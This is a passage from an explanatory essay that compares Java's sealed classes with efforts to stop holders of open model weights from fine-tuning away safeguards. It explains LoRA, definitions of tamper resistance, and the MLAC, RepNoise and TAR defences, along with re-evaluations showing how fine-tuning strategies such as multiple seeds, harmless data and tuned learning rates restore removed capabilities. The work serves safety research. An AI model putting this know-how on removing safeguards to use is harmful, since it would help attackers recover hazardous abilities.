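2. It acts only through a tool that reads it and refuses to proceed.
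3. A holder of the source controls both the artefact and the tools.
4. Therefore the restriction binds only people who keep the original artefact and the original tools.

For Shape, the text is two short phrases in the source and 14 bytes in the class file. Python's `@final` is the clearest example of the second premise, because it has no effect without a type checker. As for the third premise, a holder can edit Shape.java in any text editor, and OpenJDK publishes the source of javac and the runtime, so anyone can build a version of either with the check removed. Deleting a word is enough, so nobody needs to modify these tools. But because anyone can, hiding the restriction somewhere harder to edit would not help for long.

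C++ is an awkward case for the second premise. The direct calls that `final` produces in a library's machine code remain after a user deletes the word from the header, even though no tool reads it any more. These calls make a subclass unreliable but don't prevent anyone from writing one, and a user with the full source can remove them by recompiling the library. A restriction can also influence people directly, either by convention, as when a programmer reads `final` and respects it, or by law, as when a licence forbids changes to the source.

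One holder's edit changes only their own copy of the library. The programmer who rebuilt Shape can run Triangle on their own machine, but if they send Triangle.class to other users of the library, it will fail there because those users have the original Shape. The programmer has to persuade them to install the altered library too, and must then merge every new release of the original into it. A programmer who wants their work to be compatible with everyone else's may therefore decide not to alter Shape.

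### Compiled releases, signed code and servers

Publishing only class files protects an author from casual changes but not from a determined holder. The holder no longer has the source text, which was easiest to edit, but still has the 14 bytes, in a format that OpenJDK documents publicly. Programmers have libraries for editing class files and decompilers that turn them back into readable source. This takes more time and skill than editing the source, but it needs doing only once for each release, and the result is easy to copy.

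Signing a Java library protects other people from a holder's changes, but it restricts the holder only where somebody else controls what the machine will run, as on locked-down hardware. An author can sign a JAR, the archive in which Java developers distribute class files. The signing tool computes a digest of each file, a short number that almost certainly changes if any byte does, and signs the list of digests with a key that only the author has. If someone removes the attribute from Shape.class, the digest no longer matches, and the runtime refuses to load the class. But a holder can also delete the signature, and an ordinary Java runtime will load the unsigned copy. The holder still can't pass off the altered library as the author's to someone who insists on a valid signature.

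The third premise fails when the program runs on someone else's server. If a company keeps the graphics library on its own machines and customers only send in drawings, a customer has no Shape.class to edit and can't control the runtime, much like the user of a hosted AI model. The restriction on access alone would stop customers from adding a Triangle, even if Shape weren't `sealed`.

Sealing Shape does add protection if the company lets customers upload their own classes to run beside the library. A customer can compile Triangle on a laptop with any tools they like, but the company's runtime will read the company's Shape.class and refuse to load Triangle. The restriction therefore applies even to a customer who may be hostile. String's finality protects a program from untrusted code for the same reason. However, the protection depends on keeping uploaded code away from the library's files.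 Pressler and colleagues point out that Java code can alter a class file on disk before the runtime loads it. They leave preventing this to the operating system, on the principle that integrity is "best enforced by the infrastructure that provides" each component.

A declared restriction therefore binds people who keep the original artefact and tools, and also people who cannot replace them. Someone who holds the source is in neither group, so the restriction does not bind them.

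### What Java's designers wanted from sealing

Sealed classes weren't designed to stop holders, so none of this counts as a failure. OpenJDK's stated goals were to let an author control which code is responsible for implementing a class, to offer a clearer way of doing so than the older access rules, and to support checks that a `switch` covers every case. All three goals concern people who work with the author's version of the class. The proposal describes documenting the author's intention for readers and letting the compiler enforce it, and explicitly excludes new forms of access control from its goals.

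Most users of a library want it to work and have no reason to bypass the compiler's checks. They need a warning when they are about to do something the rest of the code can't handle, and an immediate error is much better than a wrong total on a page months later. The runtime's check also helps people whose files are out of sync.

Java's rules are designed for one team to maintain a whole sealed hierarchy. Someone who copies the source and edits it creates a separate hierarchy with its own Shape class, and may seal or unseal it.

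## What derivation means for released weights

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can derive a new model from them in two main ways. They can keep the weights fixed and train a small set of extra parameters, which is like writing a subclass, or they can retrain all the weights, which is more like editing the source code.

### Adapters and full fine-tuning

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. When the model runs, it repeatedly multiplies a list of numbers x by a matrix W₀ to get a new list, W₀x. Full fine-tuning applies the update rule to every entry of every matrix and produces a new model as large as the old one.

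Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation. It freezes W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes

W₀x + BAx

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The small number r is the rank. Training changes only A and B, which together make up the adapter. B starts as all zeros, so at first the adapter has no effect.

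For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the adapter contains

4,096 × 8 + 8 × 4,096 = 65,536

numbers. Full fine-tuning would change all 16,777,216 entries of the matrix, which is 256 times as many. The product BA is itself a 4,096 by 4,096 table, so the adapter can shift every entry of W₀, but it can't choose each shift independently.

Hu and colleagues shrank the file for each customised version of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Storing 100 versions then takes about 354 gigabytes, including one copy of the original model, instead of 35 terabytes.

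Like a subclass, an adapter is useless without its base, and many adapters can share one base. GGUF, a file format for running models on one's own computer, has a separate file type for adapters, according to ggml's specification. A Java programmer can make one method final and leave the others open, but a model's developer can't prevent adapters from being applied to a particular matrix. The holder of the weights can also compute W₀ + BA once and save the result as an ordinary set of weights. Subtracting BA from the result restores the original weights.

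Full fine-tuning, like editing source code, produces a separate, altered copy of the whole work. But a programmer who edits Shape.java chooses each change, while someone who fine-tunes a model chooses the training data, and gradient descent determines the changes to the weights.

Adapters can be effective despite their small size. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* offers the intuition that fine-tuning data is usually tiny compared with pretraining data, so using a trillion weights to record what the model learns from it seems wasteful. According to Hugging Face's guide to reproducing the lab's work, also called *LoRA Without Regret*, a well-configured adapter can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation. But Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures,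 so a developer can't assume that a safeguard that withstands one will withstand the other.

### Are weights source code?

In some ways weights look more like a compiled class file, because training turns data and code into weights roughly as a compiler turns source into bytecode.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, does not accept weights alone as source. For ordinary software, it requires the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify the program. Its Open Source AI Definition applies this rule to machine learning by requiring the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. When volunteers tried out the definition, Pythia and OLMo passed, while Llama 2 and Mixtral did not.

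Anyone who holds a model's weights can modify them directly, and developers do this themselves. A developer who wants a finished model to refuse more requests will normally fine-tune it instead of editing the training data and starting again. Retraining may be better for removing every trace of a subject, but it costs about as much as training the model the first time. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* rejects the idea that training data is a model's source code, partly because researchers don't necessarily use that data when they modify a model. Free Software Foundation slides from FOSDEM 2025 go further and deny that the non-software parts of machine learning have any equivalent of source code.

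For the purpose of preventing derivation, publishing a model's weights is closer to publishing source code than to publishing a Java class file. A class is harder to change when its author keeps the source private. Keeping training data private makes a model harder to audit or rebuild, but someone who wants to fine-tune it needs only the weights, their own data and some widely available software. The Open Source Initiative considers comparisons between AI and software "rarely productive", but this one is limited to what a holder can do with the files they have.

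### Why people modify models

Most reasons for modifying a model are harmless. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, lists several, such as adapting a model to a specialised profession or to a language that commercial developers neglect. A hospital can run a modified model on its own premises without sending patient records to another company. Small firms can build products without paying to train a model, which increases competition, and researchers can study how changing a model's weights affects its behaviour.

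Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, stresses the benefit to countries that can't train large models themselves. He cites a count of only 39 countries with public cloud regions, 30 of which offered the chips AI needs. Elsewhere, adapting a downloaded model may be the only practical way to get one that suits local needs. By 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and its users were increasingly publishing derivatives of existing ones.

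The argument for limiting the freedom to modify released weights is that some people use it to cause harm. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material, and people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Tse and colleagues add that anyone who has the weights can remove any mechanism built into them for labelling output as AI-generated, and that one person can make a harmful version and distribute it to many others.

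Gomes considers the benefits and risks inseparable, because both come from being able to run and change the model without involving its developer. Researchers working on tamper resistance hope to separate them at least partly.

### Blocking all fine-tuning or only harmful fine-tuning

A developer could try to make a model resist every kind of fine-tuning. Such a model would resemble a final class. The hospital could still run the model but couldn't adapt it to its own records.

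The more ambitious aim is to block only harmful fine-tuning. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) defines an immunized model as one that is difficult to fine-tune on a harmful task but not on other tasks. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) sets out four conditions:

- Resistance: harmful training fails, or takes too many steps for the attacker's budget.
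- Stability: the model remains about as good at harmless tasks as it was before the developer added the defence.
- Generalization: the defence works against harmful data that the developer never saw.
- Trainability: the model learns harmless tasks about as quickly as an undefended one.

The last condition is optional, since a model that nobody can train is still safe from harmful training. But the paper warns that without it, many people with harmless aims would want to undo the defence. If they succeeded and shared their method, malicious users could copy it.

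Java has no exact counterpart to this aim, because a sealed class lists the subclasses it permits and doesn't restrict their purpose. The author of `Shape` may want to forbid any subclass whose `area` method returns a negative number. No compiler can decide that for every possible method, so the author names three trusted subclasses instead, and the compiler only has to compare names. A model developer can't rely on a list of names, because the update rule works the same way whoever runs it. The purpose of the training affects the weights only through the gradients computed from the training data.

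Training data does not reliably show why someone is training a model. For example, Casper and colleagues note that offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity draw on closely intertwined abilities. People also disagree about what counts as harm, and the 2024 immunization paper acknowledges that any definition may favour some groups over others. A developer might also build a defence using examples of toxic text, while an attacker trains the model on harmful answers to questions. Whether a defence can generalise that far is an open question.

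### Careless and determined parties

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two situations. In the "safety regime", nobody is attacking the model, and the developer wants to prevent accidental misuse. In the "security regime", the developer faces motivated attackers with varying skill and money.

Accidents happen because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusal training. Tse and colleagues note that even common, harmless datasets have had this effect. A company might train a model on its customer-service records and end up with one that refuses fewer dangerous requests. Java's compiler reports a mistaken subclass immediately, but the training program shows only that the loss is falling, so the company won't notice the damage unless it tests the model's refusals again.

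A safeguard that survives a few hundred steps of ordinary training would help this company, even if an expert could remove it. The company isn't trying to get around the safeguard and would probably train with standard settings.

A determined party will look for one. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) assumes an attacker who can choose the training settings, within some budget. The 2024 immunization paper gives an attacker who holds the weights even more freedom, such as changing the model's architecture and loss function. That paper and Rosati and colleagues both exclude attackers who can afford to train a comparable model from scratch, since they don't need the released weights. The largest open models are also expensive to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers.

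A determined person who has the weights also has an advantage over the programmer who unsealed Shape, because a fine-tuned model doesn't have to be compatible with other people's copies of the original. Anyone who downloads the fine-tuned model can use it immediately, so one person may do all the work of removing a safeguard for everyone else.

### Recovery time and tamper resistance

Any measure of how well a model resists fine-tuning has to specify the fine-tuning method. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) does this by formally defining an attack protocol 𝒜, which specifies which weights to train, the update rule, the step sizes and how to choose batches. Starting from the released weights θ₀, the protocol produces θ₁, θ₂ and so on. The recovery time is the first step t at which the expected loss on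 the attacker's data is no higher than a chosen threshold ε, or infinity if that never happens.

The single-weight model with the loss (θ − 3)² shows how much the protocol matters. Training again starts at θ = 5, where the loss is 4, and the threshold is 0.5. Each step multiplies θ − 3 by (1 − 2η), and so the loss by (1 − 2η)².

| Learning rate η | Loss after each step, as a multiple of the loss before | Recovery time |
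|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.996 | 520 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 5 steps |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 step |
| 1 | 1 | Infinite |

The released weight is the same in every row. Someone who tested it only at η = 0.001 might call it resistant, and someone who tested it only at η = 1 might call it impossible to train. An attacker who can choose among all four rates needs one step. The recovery time against a family ℱ of protocols is therefore the shortest time that any of them achieves:

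τ(θ₀; ℱ) = min τ(θ₀; 𝒜), over all 𝒜 in ℱ

For a language model, the definition also needs a required level of retained ability, because an attack that ruins the model hasn't gained the attacker much. Let H be a score for the harmful ability and U a score for general ability. Then τ(θ₀; 𝒜) becomes the smallest t for which

H(θₜ) ≥ h and U(θₜ) ≥ U(θ₀) − δ

where h is the level of harmful ability that the developer wants to prevent and δ is the largest acceptable loss of general ability. A model is tamper-resistant against the family ℱ, up to a budget of T steps, if τ(θ₀; ℱ) > T. If the recovery time is infinite, the model has what the 2024 immunization paper calls strong resistance. Weak resistance means only that recovery takes longer than the budget allows.

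Suppose a developer sets h at 60% on WMDP, δ at 5 points on MMLU and T at 1,000 steps. The released model scores 57% on MMLU, and a tester tries three invented methods:

| Method | Steps to reach 60% on WMDP | MMLU at that point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400 | 35% | Too much ability lost |
| Second | 1,500 | 55% | Over budget |
| Third | 300 | 54% | Safeguard fails |

The model looks resistant after two tests, but the third shows that its recovery time is at most 300 steps. Any successful attack sets an upper limit on the recovery time, but a failed attack doesn't rule out faster recovery by other attacks in the family. Rosati and colleagues therefore distinguish a guarantee about one protocol from a robust guarantee, which must hold for every protocol in the family.

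A small δ makes a model look more resistant because it disqualifies more attacks. That may be too generous to the developer, since an attacker who wants help with one subject may not care if the model forgets others.

The number of training steps is only one measure of what an attack requires. Casper and colleagues also mention the amount of training text, computation and human effort, and note that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attacker might also rewrite the weights with little effort before training so that fewer steps are needed, and a count of training steps would not include that work.

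Researchers who study distillation, which means training a new model on another model's outputs, take a similar view of definitions. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) calls a defence meaningful only relative to a concrete attacker, defined by how many queries they can send, how many different prompts they have and what the API lets them see. It doesn't count computation on the attacker's own machine. A company can limit queries to its server, but with released weights everything happens on the holder's machine, so the budget T is what the developer expects attackers to spend, and nobody enforces it.

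### A restriction in the weights file

A developer could write a prohibition into the file itself. The safetensors format, for example, has an optional section for free-form text, which could contain

```json
"__metadata__": {"fine_tuning": "forbidden"}
```

The GGUF specification requires a file to include technical facts such as the model's architecture, but the fields for the licence's name and a link to its text are optional. A training program can use the format to find and interpret the weights without checking for permission.

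This is weaker than Java's PermittedSubclasses attribute, which a standard runtime must check. A stricter format could require training programs to refuse marked files, which would stop some careless users. A determined user would delete the entry or use another program, just as anyone with a copy of Shape.java can delete `sealed`.

Any resistance that constrains a holder must therefore be in the weights that make the model work. The holder can't delete those weights without losing the model's useful abilities. This is the main difference from a declared restriction, which serves no other function in the artefact, so the class still works after someone removes it.

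But the holder can still change the weights. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning difficult enough. A holder can also always discard the released weights and train from random ones, or start from another open model with weaker safeguards. No safeguard can make recovering a blocked capability take more effort than the easiest of these alternatives. Strong resistance is therefore possible only against a restricted set of methods that excludes these alternatives.

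### The comparison with cryptography

One might object that cryptography also only makes attacks harder. Anyone who intercepts an encrypted message can try every possible key, yet encryption is still useful. If making attacks harder is enough for banks, it might be enough for model weights.

The objection is right that a safeguard doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful, but the work needed to break one varies enormously. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An attacker testing a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the user.

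Nobody has shown anything similar for fine-tuning. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, Rosati and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of defences that slow training, an attacker with enough knowledge can restore fast training using resources that grow only in proportion to the size of the model.

Encryption and open weights also differ in what the attacker has. Encryption protects a message from people without the key, while the intended reader has the key and can do anything with the contents. With open weights, the intended user and the possible attacker receive the same files. The weights must work normally on the attacker's machine, which can also compute their gradients, so the developer keeps no secret from the attacker. A developer could withhold a key or part of the model, but the release would then no longer be open weights in the usual sense.

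A guarantee comparable to a cryptographic one would require a lower bound on the work needed for recovery. The bound would have to hold for every method within a stated budget, including methods that rewrite the weights before training. It would have to count all the attacker's work, which would have to grow much faster than the developer's. The guarantee could assume that some mathematical problem is hard, as many cryptographic guarantees do, as long as the assumption was explicit and other researchers could try to refute it. The bound would also have to be high enough to be useful in practice. A proof that recovery takes at least 1,000 steps would be a theoretical achievement, but it wouldn't deter an attacker who can run that many in an afternoon.

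## Training a model to resist fine-tuning

Without a guarantee of that kind, a developer can still try to make a safeguard hard to remove and then measure how well it resists removal. One method is to simulate the attack before releasing the model. The developer fine-tunes a copy on harmful data, measures how much harmful ability appears, and adjusts the original so that the next attempt is less effective. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) works this way. Several outside groups have tested it, mostly with worse results than its designers reported.

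### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed training models so that they are hard to adapt to chosen harmful tasks. They expected the weights of powerful models to become public sooner or later, since Meta's Llama had leaked online despite restricted access. Their aim was that an attacker should gain nothing from having the weights. For a given task, they measured the gain as

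gain(θ) = best score starting from θ − best score starting from random weights

Both scores come from fine-tuning on the same small set of examples, with the same effort spent finding good settings. An ideal self-destructing model has a gain of zero or less on the harmful task and stays useful for everything else.

Their training method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), has two nested loops. The inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for K steps, which gives the weights θ₁, θ₂ and so on up to θ_K. The outer loop then changes the original weights θ to reduce

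L_desired(θ) − (1/K) Σ L_harmful(θₖ)

The first term keeps the model good at a desired task. The second improves the outer loop's score when the copy still does badly at the harmful task after fine-tuning. Researchers had used similar nested loops to prepare models to learn new tasks quickly, but Henderson and colleagues used them to make a harmful task harder to learn.

They tested the method on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using a collection of short professional biographies. The desired task was identifying each person's profession, and the task to block was identifying their gender. They first replaced all the pronouns with "they", because otherwise even a model with random weights could learn to identify gender from ten examples.

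After MLAC, fine-tuning the model to identify gender worked about as well as training from random weights, even though the simulated attacker could try 50 combinations of settings. Rehearsing 16 steps of fine-tuning during MLAC was enough to withstand attempts of up to 1,000 steps. An older method, which removed information about gender without rehearsing any fine-tuning, had no apparent effect.

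The demonstration used a tiny model and one harmful task. The outer loop had also trained directly on the desired task, so the experiment did not establish whether other people could still fine-tune the model for their own harmless tasks. Henderson and colleagues expected attackers to find ways around some of these defences.

### Turning harmful knowledge into noise

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, took a different route that involves no rehearsal. Their method, RepNoise, changes a model's internal activity, the numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model processes text. The loss has three parts:

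L = L_harmless + α · L_noise − β · L_harmful

The first part keeps the model good at harmless text. The middle part is small when the model's activity on harmful text looks like random noise in every layer. The last part has a minus sign, so it makes the model worse at predicting harmful text.

The noise term matters because a model can stop producing harmful text while most of its layers still process that text as before. Fine-tuning can then restore the harmful output with few changes. When Rosati and colleagues left out the noise term, the defence failed against stronger attempts to undo it.

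Rosati and colleagues tested their defence, RepNoise, on Llama-2-7B-chat by fine-tuning the model on up to 10,000 harmful answers and scoring its responses for harmfulness from 0 to 1. The undefended and RepNoise models both started at 0.05, but the undefended model ended between 0.47 and 0.74 and the RepNoise model between 0.08 and 0.13. Extra refusal training gave no protection, with final scores of 0.74 to 0.76. They claimed that RepNoise protects only against harmful data similar to the data used to build it.

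### How TAR works

Tamirisa and colleagues combined the two ideas. They released TAR in 2024 and published it at a machine-learning conference the following year. To remove hazardous knowledge from a model, TAR proceeds as follows:

1. Apply an initial safeguard. Like RepNoise, it pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards random values while preserving its performance on ordinary text.
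2. Copy the weights and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
3. At regular points along the way, test the copy on hazardous text that the simulated attacker did not train on, and compute how its weights would have to change for the attack to fail.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with other simulated attacks. Average the results, add a correction that protects general ability, and update the original weights.
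5. Discard the copies and return to step 2.

Tamirisa and colleagues made 750 of these outer updates. Measuring at several points lets one simulated attack replace many shorter ones, which saves a lot of computation.

In mathematical form, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the copy's weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over the attacks in the training set. L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is low when the attack has failed. The numbers λ_TR and λ_retain set how much each goal counts. The second loss, L_retain, applies to the original model on ordinary text:

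L_retain(θ) = L_LM(θ) + ‖h(θ) − h(θ₀)‖²

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next word, h(θ) is the model's internal activity, and θ₀ is the model after the initial safeguard. The squared difference penalizes changes in how the model processes ordinary text.

The gradient in step 3 shows how to change the copy, but the developer has to change the original. An exact calculation would trace the effect of each original weight through every step of the simulated attack, which takes too much computation for a model with billions of weights. As a shortcut, TAR treats the difference between the copy and the original as fixed and applies the copy's gradient to the original.

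In the single-weight model, suppose the harmful loss is (θ − 3)² and the original is at θ = 5. One simulated step at a learning rate of 0.1 moves the copy to 4.6. If the developer wants the copy's harmful loss to be high, L_TR could be −(θ − 3)², whose gradient at 4.6 is −3.2. The exact gradient for the original would be −2.56, because moving the original by 1 moves the copy by only 0.8. TAR uses −3.2, so an outer step at the same learning rate moves the original from 5 to 5.32 instead of 5.256. This step is in the right direction but slightly too large. In a large model, after 64 simulated steps, the direction may be somewhat wrong too.

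### Entropy instead of negated loss

That example used the attacker's loss with the sign reversed, as Henderson and colleagues had done. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this worked badly for large language models.

The attacker's loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the actual next word. This loss has no upper limit, so trying to maximise it can make training unstable. The model also learned to make the loss very large in the first few steps of each simulated attack, while it remained low in later steps. Training can reward this because it averages the loss across steps. For example, if the developer measures an attack at four points, losses of 40, 2, 2 and 2 have an average of 11.5, which is higher than a steady loss of 7, even though the attacker has succeeded by the second point.

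A high starting loss alone does little to slow an attacker. In the single-weight model, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5, an attacker needs 5 steps from a starting loss of 4 and 15 steps from a starting loss of 400. Each step removes the same fraction of the loss, so multiplying the starting loss by 100 only triples the number of steps. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore wanted the attacker's loss to stay flat during fine-tuning.

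Their solution was to maximise entropy, a measure of how undecided the model is about the next word:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The sum runs over every word that could come next. In a language with only four words, the two measures can rank the same models differently:

| Probabilities, correct word first | Attacker's loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.17 |
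| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

Negated loss favours the second row, where the model is confidently wrong, while entropy favours the third, where the model is only guessing. A confidently wrong model can still reveal information. Henderson and colleagues noticed that in their two-answer task, anyone could recover the right answers from a model that was always wrong by swapping its outputs, so they had to add a correction to prevent this.

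The simulated attacks eventually failed at every measuring point when entropy was the target. Entropy has a natural ceiling, so a very high value at one point can't make up for low values elsewhere. The ceiling can't be the whole explanation, though, because Tamirisa and colleagues also capped the negated loss in their comparison, and the attacks still succeeded in the later steps.

The flat loss lasted well beyond the 64 steps of the rehearsals. In one 1,000-step attack, the attacker's loss never fell below 7. Against an older unlearning method, the same attack needed fewer than 20 steps to bring the loss down to the level at which hazardous knowledge returns. Longer rehearsals gave longer protection, but Tamirisa and colleagues stopped at 64 steps to limit computation.

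### What TAR's designers found

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and then tried to restore its hazardous knowledge by fine-tuning. They made 26 different attempts for biosecurity and 24 each for chemistry and cybersecurity, repeated every attempt three times, and averaged the scores on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge:

| Subject | Model | MMLU at release | WMDP at release | WMDP after fine-tuning |
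|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Undefended | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Biosecurity | TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | Undefended | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Chemistry | TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | Undefended | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Cybersecurity | TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

Guessing gives about 25%, so most of the hazardous knowledge seemed to remain inaccessible. By comparison, a model treated with the unlearning method published with WMDP started at 31.2% in biosecurity and rose to 64.9%.

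The defense reduced the model's general knowledge. The biosecurity version lost 12.6 points on MMLU, nearly a third of the undefended model's margin over guessing. A developer can choose a milder version by reducing λ_TR. At a quarter of the usual value, the model scored 62.5% on MMLU and 39.9% on biosecurity after the fine-tuning attempts. The usual setting therefore lowered the hazardous score by another 4.7 points but general knowledge by another 7.8, which many developers would consider a poor trade-off.

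Tamirisa and colleagues also tested TAR's two stages separately. With the initial safeguard alone, biosecurity knowledge was 27.3% at release but rose to 61.6% after fine-tuning. With rehearsal alone, it was 47.3% at release and averaged 35.5% after fine-tuning. Nearly all the resistance therefore came from the rehearsals, while the initial safeguard mainly reduced what users could get from the released model without fine-tuning it.

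Harmless fine-tuning still worked in the one subject tested, economics. Training the biosecurity version on economics raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP score rose by only 2 points. When TAR blocks an attempt to restore hazardous knowledge, the model's general ability also collapses. Tamirisa and colleagues accept this because they consider keeping the model useful to be the attacker's responsibility, but they acknowledge that the collapse could also hurt an honest user whose data happens to include some hazardous text.

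TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. For this version, the tamper-resistance loss was low if the copy still preferred a refusal to a harmful answer after the simulated attack. The test measured how often a set of jailbreaks obtained a harmful answer. After five fine-tuning attempts, the jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on average with TAR's model and 72.5% with the ordinary Llama model. Before any fine-tuning, they succeeded more often with TAR's model (31.4%) than with the ordinary one (14.7%). TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

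The refusal safeguard may have been weaker because the knowledge is still in the model, so an attacker only has to stop the model from refusing.

### Running the same tests again

In their original abstract, Tamirisa and colleagues described safeguards that survive "thousands of steps" of fine-tuning. They later corrected "thousands" to "hundreds", after Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined the released versions of TAR and RepNoise in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*.

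Qi and colleagues began by rerunning three of the designers' own published attempts on TAR five times each, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the order in which the training data is shuffled. In the original tests, two of these attempts had failed completely and the third had raised the biosecurity score to about 45%. In the new runs, the best result for each attempt was above 60%, not far below the undefended model's score.

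The cause was a fault in a widely used software library, which ignored the seeds Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen, so their test attacks used only data orders that had already occurred in the rehearsals. After correcting this, they found the protection was consistent for 500 steps but varied from run to run at 1,000.

RepNoise had a similar problem. Its designers' code didn't shuffle the data at all, and when Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on, some fine-tuning runs left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. When they also rewrote the fine-tuning program with standard software, attacks on both defences succeeded more reliably.

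An attacker can run the same attempt several times and keep the best result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt has a 30% chance of restoring a WMDP score of 65% and otherwise leaves it at 25%. The average is

0.3 × 65% + 0.7 × 25% = 37%

which looks like a fairly successful defence. But the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The average describes what happens to someone who tries once and gives up.

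An average also depends on which attempts are included. The first version of the TAR tests included 28, of which 20 were variations on fine-tuning with the same data. Only two used a method that Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves reported as largely defeating the safeguard. Those two had little effect on the average, though a real attacker could use that method every time.

It is also unclear whether TAR had removed the knowledge in the first place. The first released version scored about 25% on the biosecurity questions when asked in the standard format. When Qi and colleagues asked the same questions as part of a chat and read the whole answer, it scored more than 45% without any fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to hazardous text in the data meant to preserve general ability. They removed the text and trained a second version, which no longer had this weakness, but Qi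 and colleagues found it overly sensitive to ordinary biology questions.

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned both defended models on data unrelated to the blocked subject. Such data can't teach a model hazardous facts, yet much of the lost ability came back. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough. The knowledge must therefore have remained in the weights in some form, so "unlearning" is a misleading name for what these methods did. In TAR's case, they suspected that some attempts had failed because the fine-tuning became unstable and damaged the model.

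### TamperBench

Rerunning published tests can show that a defence is weaker than it seemed, but it doesn't compare defences fairly. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to do that. They tested 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. Some of these attacks used harmful data, others used harmless data, and one altered the model's internal states while it ran.

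For each model and kind of tampering, a program tried 40 combinations of settings. It then selected the most harmful version of the model, as measured by StrongREJECT, that had lost no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that tests general ability. A model that started at 50%, for example, could fall to 45%.

All 21 models scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT after at least one kind of tampering. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights scored 0.86 to 0.90. Hossain and colleagues ran a smaller set of tests on models with 32 and 70 billion weights, which scored 0.88 and 0.93.

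Without the limit on lost ability, the search sometimes produced models that scored as harmful but could do little. Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score, for example, dropped from 59% to 18%. The results with the limit are more worrying, because the models that Hossain and colleagues counted as successfully tampered with kept nearly all their abilities.

TAR had a modest effect, reducing the worst StrongREJECT score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any tampering, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. The lost ability may also account for part of the gain in safety, because vague or unconvincing answers score low on StrongREJECT.

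Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models, in case the released versions were unrepresentative. TAR lowered the average score across harmful attempts from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and made no difference on the other two. Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, ruined the Llama models for honest users by cutting their MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, but did not stop attackers, whose harmful attempts still scored at least 0.70 on average.

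These results don't directly contradict the designers' figures for biosecurity, because TamperBench measures whether a model will comply with harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues say they did not study defences meant to keep knowledge out of a model. TAR's designers had themselves reported only a small benefit for refusals. Qi and colleagues provide the stronger evidence against TAR as a way to remove knowledge.

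### Protection against accidents

The defences did better when Hossain and colleagues weakened the fine-tuning attempts by limiting them to 64 steps and making only 2% of the training data harmful. A company would be in roughly this position if it fine-tuned a model on 10,000 customer-service records, 200 of which happened to contain harmful exchanges. The researchers also searched for the best settings for two of the defences instead of using the defaults.

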